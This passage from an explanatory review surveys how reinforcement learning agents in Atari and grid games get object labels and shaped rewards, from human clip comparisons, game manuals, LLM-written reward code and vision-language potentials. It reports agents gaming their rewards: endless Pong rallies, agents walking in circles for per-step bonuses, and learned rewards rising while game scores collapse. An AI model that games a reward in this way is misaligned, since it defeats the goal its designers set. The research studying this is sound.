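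Tsividis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They wanted to model how people learn, and people don't start from zero, so they built in knowledge about objects, agents and contact similar to what infants seem to have. They say they didn't intend the deep learning agents as a rival explanation of human learning. They also leave open whether EMPA's approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well, and whether a machine could learn this knowledge from experience alone. *Synthesizing World Models For Bilevel Planning* (2025), which continues this line of research, calls the rule languages of such systems restrictive and says that their planning doesn't scale. That is close to the critic's view, but the paper proposes a richer system of the same kind, with rules written as programs.

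### Do agents with labels understand the game better?

An agent that receives a list of objects can still learn to rely on the wrong one. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. Earlier research found that agents learn this shortcut, including agents that receive object lists. The list makes the shortcut easy to find because it gives the opponent's position as explicitly as the ball's.

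In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes bytes in memory while a game runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving away from it. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars are stopped. An agent that had learned the game properly should do at least as well in these versions as in the original.

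The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and then played the altered ones without further training. On the usual scale, where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, the scores of PPO agents that worked from pixels fell by an average of 1.2. The average fall was 0.6 or 0.7 for three kinds of PPO agent that received object information through a neural network, and only 0.2 for a fourth kind, SCoBots, which turns its object list into a decision tree.

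As expected, colour changes barely affected the agents with object information, but changes to a game's rules still lowered their scores sharply in most cases. It is also possible to limit the damage without labels. IMPALA, which works from pixels with a larger network and a different training method, fell by 0.5, less than three of the four object-based agents. These falls are measured in points on the scale, so an agent that started with a lower score had less room to fall.

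People coped much better with the changes. Each participant practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. One of those two was Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, where the researchers suspect that tiredness or habits from the old maze lowered scores.

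The comparison favours people in one respect, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game and the agents could not. That probably explains part of the human gain in games with new rules, but it doesn't explain why an agent does worse at crossing a road once the traffic has stopped.

### Using labels only at the start of training

If labels are expensive, an agent might use them only early in training. Ye and colleagues tried this with H²RL. During pretraining, logical rules use the object list from OCAtari to select skills such as climbing or dodging coconuts. One rule for Seaquest, a submarine game, sends the player up for air if oxygen is low, at least one diver is aboard and no enemy is in the way. The neural network learns alongside the rules or from the moves they produce. Afterwards, the network can play from the screen alone.

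The clearest results come from Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey at the top of the screen. Ordinary agents stay in a bottom corner and punch monkeys for points. Besides PPO, the researchers tested DQN and C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of their average.

| Agent in Kangaroo | Average score | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 3 | Reached floor 4 |
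|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DQN | 14,822 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C51 | 13,854 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, with the rules still active | 5,351 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| DQN after pretraining | 114,665 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C51 after pretraining | 8,193 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Kangaroo, the score alone is a poor guide to how far an agent climbed. The pretrained C51 agent reached the fourth floor every time but scored less than the one that never left the ground. Staying in the corner was still not the best way to score points, since the pretrained DQN agent scored almost eight times as much as the ordinary one. The early points stopped the agents from discovering where the larger rewards were. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling earned more than people scored by playing normally.

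In Seaquest, pretraining lowered the scores of all three algorithms. PPO fell from 3,247 to 1,802, DQN from 3,259 to 1,966 and C51 from 4,381 to 2,774. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or skills for this game were not good enough. After further ordinary training, the pretrained PPO network reached 4,759, which is higher than PPO's original 3,247. Some of that improvement may come from the second round of training rather than from pretraining.

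Besides labels, the method relied on experts in each game, who chose the skills, the altered versions of the game in which to practise them, and a separate reward for each skill. To test the labels alone, Ye and colleagues gave an ordinary PPO agent the object list as well as the screen. It scored 14,247 in Kangaroo and never reached the third floor. In Seaquest it scored 1,848, well below PPO without the list, and in Donkey Kong the two did about the same.

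Object grids likewise barely changed A3C's score in Ms. Pac-Man. That result and EMPA's failures without planned exploration suggest that labels help mainly when another part of the system can use them to choose goals, split the reward or predict what will happen. The OCAtari paper provides some evidence against this. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents using only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. With a small network and no tuning, these agents matched or beat agents that used pixels in eight games. The results may differ because an agent given only object positions can't ignore them, while an agent that also has the screen must learn which input to rely on.

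### Finding objects without labels

A network can learn from unlabelled images to pick out objects. It is usually trained to describe an image as a set of separate pieces and then redraw the image from them, which should be easier when each piece matches an object. This method does badly on many Atari games because a ball may be only a few pixels across, so leaving it out barely changes the redrawn image.

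*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) added two hints from video. The first is that objects tend to move. A program compares successive frames to find which pixels have moved, and the network learns to look for objects there. The second is that objects don't vanish from one frame to the next. If the detected object nearest to one in the previous frame is also the most similar to it, the network learns to describe the two alike and to keep its descriptions of other objects distinct.

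Across eight Atari games, the hints raised the average F1 score of SPACE, a leading network of this kind, from 38% to 85%. The gains varied greatly by game. In the later OCAtari comparison, which lists the improved detector as SPOC, the score rose from 0.4% to 90.5% in Ms. Pac-Man but only from 3.6% to 40.2% in Tennis. It fell slightly in Space Invaders, where SPACE already did well.

Motion doesn't help the network find the key and the door in the corridor, because they never move. It must find them from the redrawing task alone. It also doesn't name the objects it finds. To check whether its descriptions could be used to tell classes apart, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 64 labelled examples per class. They also needed labels to measure the detector's accuracy, and took them from OCAtari. Discovery without labels can reduce the work for a new game, but checking whether it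 succeeded still requires some labelled frames.

Another compromise is to label only a few frames by hand. In OC-STORM, a method from 2025, a person outlines the important objects in those frames, and a segmentation network pretrained on other videos to follow outlined shapes finds the same objects in new frames. The agent learns how the game behaves from these objects and the screen. Because the method doesn't need access to the game's memory, it also works for modern games. A person still has to choose which objects matter in each new game.

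Language models can write some of the vocabulary in place of people. The HackAtari paper, by Delfosse and colleagues, describes BlendRL, a 2025 system by Shindo and colleagues in which a language model writes the statements that the agent's rules use, such as "an enemy is close by". But BlendRL scored far below PPO in Ye and colleagues' tests, with 117 in Seaquest and 1,482 in Kangaroo.

### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

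The most ambitious way to avoid labels is to take a large model that has already learned about objects from text and images and let it work out an unfamiliar game on its own. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closest to measuring this. It consists of small abstract games on a coloured grid, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

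Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been very fast. The April 2026 revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the highest score by a leading model at the time of release was 0.50%. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and the foundation treats the Standard one as the fair basis for comparing models.

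These scores show that a system can now make sense of many new games without anyone labelling the objects in them. That was hard to foresee in 2021, when deep learning agents needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn games that people finished in under a thousand. But ARC-AGI-3 tests whole systems, so its scores don't measure object labelling separately. A model may divide the screen correctly but fail because it misunderstood the goal, or it may find a winning pattern without a clear idea of the objects. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The games were equally hard to see with either harness, so the 37-point gap probably has little to do with recognising objects.

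The grids are also much cleaner than a camera image, or even an Atari screen with blinking ghosts. A more direct test would be to have such a model list the objects in frames from many games, then compare its answers with human-checked labels. OCAtari's lists could provide those labels for some Atari games, after corrections for hidden objects and missing mazes.

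## Who decides what each object or step is worth

Someone has to decide which objects on the screen the agent should touch, even when the list of objects is perfect. In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA chased blue ghosts and fled from the others only because people had given them opposite weights. Researchers have since tried to get this judgement from people who compare clips, from game manuals, and from language and vision-language models. These methods differ most in what people still have to supply.

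### Choosing the better of two clips

People often find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train agents without showing them the real reward. Ibarz and colleagues later built on this method, in which people choose between short clips of play. A neural network learns a reward r̂ for each moment of play from their choices, using the formula

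P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ in clip 2)]

If the first clip's rewards total 2 and the second's total 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to about 71%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices more probable, while the agent learns from the latest version of r̂.

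If people keep preferring clips in which the car doesn't crash, the network can learn from the pixels that crashes are bad, without anyone naming an object or writing a weight. People can also use comparisons to set a different goal for the same game. In the Atari racing game Enduro, the normal aim is to pass other cars, but Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to drive level with them instead. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious hand-written reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

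Every new task takes human time, which ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. For each of seven Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. At the US minimum wage, about 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36, compared with $25 for the computing. With only 700 comparisons, simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level.

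#### When raters reward progress

In Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices between clips beat one trained on the game's real score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns the reward. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing, which shaped the reward. Simulated raters that followed the real score didn't favour this progress, and the agent they trained struggled. Something similar happened with Ant, a four-legged robot. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and this seems to have helped more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright in the original reward.

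Each of these human-trained results comes from a single run. When Ibarz and colleagues made a similar comparison, human choices beat simulated ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and raters' attempts to guide the agent backfired in three other games. The bonus that people add through their choices isn't written down, so it is harder to check than a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for a key.

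#### Why the labelling can't stop early

A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. People can correct errors in the reward while they are still comparing clips, but a designer cannot safely reuse a finished reward network.

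Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Their recordings of an expert player typically halved the human time needed for a given level of play. A program could also use the recordings to generate comparisons without a human, by assuming that any expert clip was better than a clip of the early agent. This helped in the three games where exploration was hardest but hurt in Breakout, where the recorded player wasn't very good.

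### Rewards from the instruction manual

People wrote down what is good and bad in many games long ago. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a system, Read and Reward, that uses the manuals published by the makers of Atari games.

1. A word-frequency measure picks out ten important objects from the manual.
2. A question-answering model finds passages about the aim of the game and about what happens when the player hits each object.
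3. A larger language model reads these passages and answers a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" with yes or no.
4. During play, a program draws a box around each object and checks for overlaps with the player's box. Contact earns the agent 5 if the answer was yes and costs it 5 if the answer was no.

The third step is needed because manuals leave out a lot. The Skiing manual mentions that hitting an obstacle loses time and that the fastest run wins, but the reader has to infer that trees are bad.

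This gives the sign of each reward weight but not its size. A ghost and a pellet get the same 5 points, with opposite signs. The exact number matters little, because most reinforcement learning programs clip large rewards, and Wu and colleagues expect any value between 2 and 50 to produce the same behaviour. HRA gives a blue ghost a much larger weight than a pellet, and that difference would be lost. A single answer for "ghost" also can't distinguish ghosts the agent should flee from ghosts it should chase, unless the detector reports blue ghosts as a separate kind of object.

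Wu and colleagues made the rewards sparse in three games by withholding the score until the end of each game. The table shows the scores without and with the manual. A2C is a standard algorithm, like PPO, and R2D1 is a version of R2D2 that runs on one machine.

| Algorithm | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
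| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The manual helped in every case, but the Ms. Pac-Man scores are far below the 25,304 achieved by HRA, whose agent received points as it earned them. A second set of results, averaged over three runs, is broadly similar except that A2C with the manual scores −4.5 in Breakout. Breakout never deducts points, so that figure is presumably a mistake.

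When Wu and colleagues stopped withholding the score, the manual no longer improved the final result, although it still sped up training. They report speed-ups for Agent57 ranging from 1.67 times in Tennis to 112 times in Breakout, but the text contradicts the table's caption about whether the score was delayed in those runs. The manual seems to be most useful when the game gives little feedback.

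#### What the manual leaves to people

The manual doesn't give the ghost's position on the screen. For the three games in the table, Wu and colleagues labelled about 15 frames by hand with each object's name and coordinates, then fitted a simple formula that calculates those coordinates from the game's memory. This labelling takes very little work, but the method needs access to the memory and fails when several objects of the same kind appear together.

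Skiing often shows several trees at once, so the team tried to avoid hand labels there. They trained SPACE, the unsupervised object finder, on 50,000 frames and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words, to name what it found. The system sometimes put the skier and a tree in one box labeled "tree", and the agent then got no penalty for hitting the tree. In another frame, the system missed a flag beside the skier, so the agent got no reward for the flag. Wu and colleagues considered Skiing one of the easiest Atari games for object detection, with clear shapes on a white background.

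The Skiing agent scored about 60% better than random play and did better than plain A2C and MuZero, though Agent57 scored much higher after far more training. The paper reports using 1,000 times fewer frames than the best earlier methods in one place and more than 10 times fewer in another. The team had far more trouble finding the trees than obtaining the judgement about them, which took almost no effort.

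### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the bonus as a program, including the size of each reward. Two systems published in 2024 showed that this could work. Eureka had GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots, tested hundreds of candidates in parallel and kept improving the better ones. Text2Reward produced reward code from a description of the task and a compact summary of the environment.

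In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the programs that go wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward function for each of nine grid games and trained PPO agents with these functions for 3,000 episodes. In the "one attempt" condition, the model wrote the function once. In the "refined" condition, an agent first trained on the draft for 500 episodes, and the model then received the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and could revise its code. This cycle ran up to three times. The table shows the average success rate over the last 100 episodes, for ten runs per condition.

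| Game | No shaping | One attempt | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
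| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The largest gain is on DoorKey 8×8, from 2.3% to 97.6%. The unshaped agent reached only 4.7% when given the extra episodes that refinement used. The low starting point partly reflects the training setup, since Sharony and colleagues' agents solved the 8×8 grid without shaping. In KeyCorridor, the refined code did much better than the hand-written reward, which suggests the hand-written one wasn't very good.

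In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a strip of lava, the agent did worse with one attempt at a bonus than with no bonus (38.2% compared with 64.4%). Refinement recovered part of the loss. In FourRooms, every kind of shaping did worse than none, including the kind written by people. A designer who adds a machine-written bonus without training an unshaped agent for comparison wouldn't notice that the bonus had made the agent worse.

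#### How the programs went wrong

Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake and a rarer one.

- **Reward flooding.** The program pays the agent on every step for something easy. One DoorKey function paid 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
- **Misreading the environment.** For example, the model treats action 0 as a direction when it means "turn left", or reads a piece of information that the game doesn't provide.
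- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. Wang and colleagues found this harder to tell apart from ordinary training trouble.

The first mistake is the same one that made the bicycle agent ride in circles. A DoorKey run shows how revision can fix it. The first draft gave sensible rewards of 0.2 for taking the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. An agent trained briefly on this draft succeeded 29% of the time. Over three revisions, the model removed the holding bonus, raised the door reward to 0.3 and added a penalty for standing still too long. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

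When the model writes only one reward function, success depends heavily on luck. The average success rate for DoorKey 8×8 was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points, so some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They estimate that differences between the reward functions accounted for 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. Writing three functions and keeping the best after a short test raised the success rate to 92.3%.

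Some of the warnings were false. One rule triggers a reward-hacking warning if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. Two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, have no success signal, so their success rate was always recorded as zero. Their rewards were in the hundreds or thousands. The warning therefore appeared after every test, and the model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. Replacing the rule stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement.

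#### What the statistics support

The improvement from one attempt to refinement overstates the value of feedback, because refinement also came with a list of common mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the warnings and left only the numbers, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the list without the warnings raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a few lines of advice that people wrote after studying earlier failures.

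In a stricter comparison, the one-attempt model received the same advice and a complete description of the game's interface. Each pair of runs started from the same first draft.

| Model | Game | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
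| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, as Wang and colleagues stress. With ten pairs per row and such variable results, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. With Haiku, a method that wrote two functions, kept the better one and revised it twice without the warnings did at least as well on average.

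This caveat applies only to refinement. In the original experiment, the refined agents' advantage over unshaped ones in DoorKey 8×8, KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup survived correction, so the evidence that machine-written bonuses can help in some sparse-reward games is fairly strong. It is much less certain whether a good model needs training results to write a good bonus.

#### Names that people had already supplied

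The reward programs look easy to write partly because the game gives them detailed information. On every step, it reports the agent's position, direction and what it is carrying. A plain-text field records events such as opening a door. The full description given to the models in the stricter comparison also lists the numeric code for each kind of object in the agent's view, including 4 for a door, 5 for a key and 9 for lava. A bonus for picking up the key then takes two or three lines of code to check whether the agent is now carrying a key and whether it has already received the bonus.

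The people who made the game and its interface had already labeled the objects before the language model wrote any reward weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such an interface and make no claim about agents that see only pixels.

When they removed the text field, success on DoorKey 8×8 fell by 2.2 points, which is within the noise, and success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, though with only five runs each. The model still had access to what the agent was carrying, so this shows only that one label was redundant. The language models may also have been trained on these games, or on code for them, which would make the results a poor guide to a completely new environment.

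When the labels already exist, the remaining cost is small. Wang and colleagues estimate that the language-model calls logged for their three-model comparison cost $9.49 in total, about a quarter of the cost of the human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for a single Atari game.

### Potentials from pictures

A vision-language model can estimate progress from an image, without named fields. Its estimates will often be wrong, and an agent that receives them directly as reward may learn the wrong task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore uses them to build a potential function.

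Their program takes random pairs of images from the agent's own experience and shows them to the model along with a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. The model describes what the images share and how they differ, and then answers which one is closer to the goal or that it has no preference. A second network learns to give each image a score r(s) from these answers, with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. The potential is

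Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if the episode has ended

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An image with a score of 0 gets a potential of 0.45, and one with a score of 2 gets about 0.79. If γ is 0.99, moving from the first to the second earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.79 − 0.45, or about 0.33.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the reward for reaching the goal positive. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent loses at most 0.9 in potential and still gains at least 0.1. Without a limit, the reward for success could be negative, as it was in the corridor after a constant was added to every potential.

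The program keeps requesting new comparisons as the agent reaches new situations. After each update, it recalculates the bonuses in the replay buffer.

#### Results with a weak judge

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from a set called Meta-World and three in a kitchen. They used two fairly small models that each run on one graphics card. In every task, the agents learned faster on average over five runs than agents with only the sparse reward. The gain was clear in five tasks and slight in the other two, opening a drawer and opening a door. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable than in the simpler scenes. In a button-pressing task, the method beat a reward that people had written with full knowledge of the objects' positions.

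The models compared images poorly. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task, showed the model every pair in both orders, and checked its answers against the true distances. Excluding cases where the model had no preference, accuracy ranged from 47.7% for the drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. In Meta-World, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which picture was second. Its accuracy on the button task was only 59.4%.

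An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, trains a network on the same kind of answers but uses its output directly as reward. Müller and Kudenko added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F for a fair comparison. It did about as well as their method on the window and microwave tasks, but it hindered learning on the button task and two kitchen tasks because the models' mistakes rewarded the wrong behaviour.

#### Why errors cost time and not the optimum

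The invariance theorem implies that a potential leaves the best policy unchanged even if it ranks all the states in reverse order. To measure how much wrong answers slow training, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They trained 20 agents at each error rate to open a door.

The agent learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with gains starting at about 60% accuracy. When most or all of the answers were wrong, the potential pushed the agent away from the door, and the shaped agent tended to do worse than the unshaped one early on. It still learned to open the door and eventually did better than the unshaped agent. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misguided bonus may have made it explore more.

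That last result may not carry over to other tasks. A delay like the one at the wall could last longer than the training budget allows, in which case training would fail. The guarantee makes a weak judge safer to use, but someone should still measure how often the judge is right.

#### The labels that remained

For the potential, a person has to write little beyond a short description of the goal, which Müller and Kudenko present as the only thing needed. They also reworded two kitchen goals by hand, one to explain that the light switch was on a panel above the stove and the other to specify the top left burner. They removed some coloured markers from the Meta-World images in case these distracted the model.

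The rest of the experiment used far more information. The agent learned from a list of numbers that included the positions of the robot and the objects, not from the images. The environment reward was 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position, which a simulator can check exactly. On a real kitchen counter, someone would have to build a detector to supply these positions and this reward. The vision-language model replaced the human judgement about progress, but the agent's input and the environment reward still relied on object labels.

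### Marks for single steps of reasoning

The amount of human labeling is also a concern when developers train language models to solve mathematics problems. A reward for only the final answer is sparse, and one wrong line can spoil a long solution, so it helps to know which steps were sound. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. At ten seconds per mark, which is probably too fast for difficult mathematics, the labeling would take more than 2,200 hours.

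Later that year, *Math-Shepherd* replaced these marks with an automatic estimate. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the method counts how many attempts reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from just before a step but only one of eight succeeds from just after it, the step was probably a mistake. The success rate is roughly the value of a state. People need to supply only the problems and their final answers, which are much easier to collect than judgments of each line.

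Unlike human marks, the estimates can make a bad step look good, because a model can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on such estimates were worse at locating mistakes than networks trained on the smaller, human-marked PRM800K dataset. To measure this, they needed test solutions in which human experts had marked the first error.
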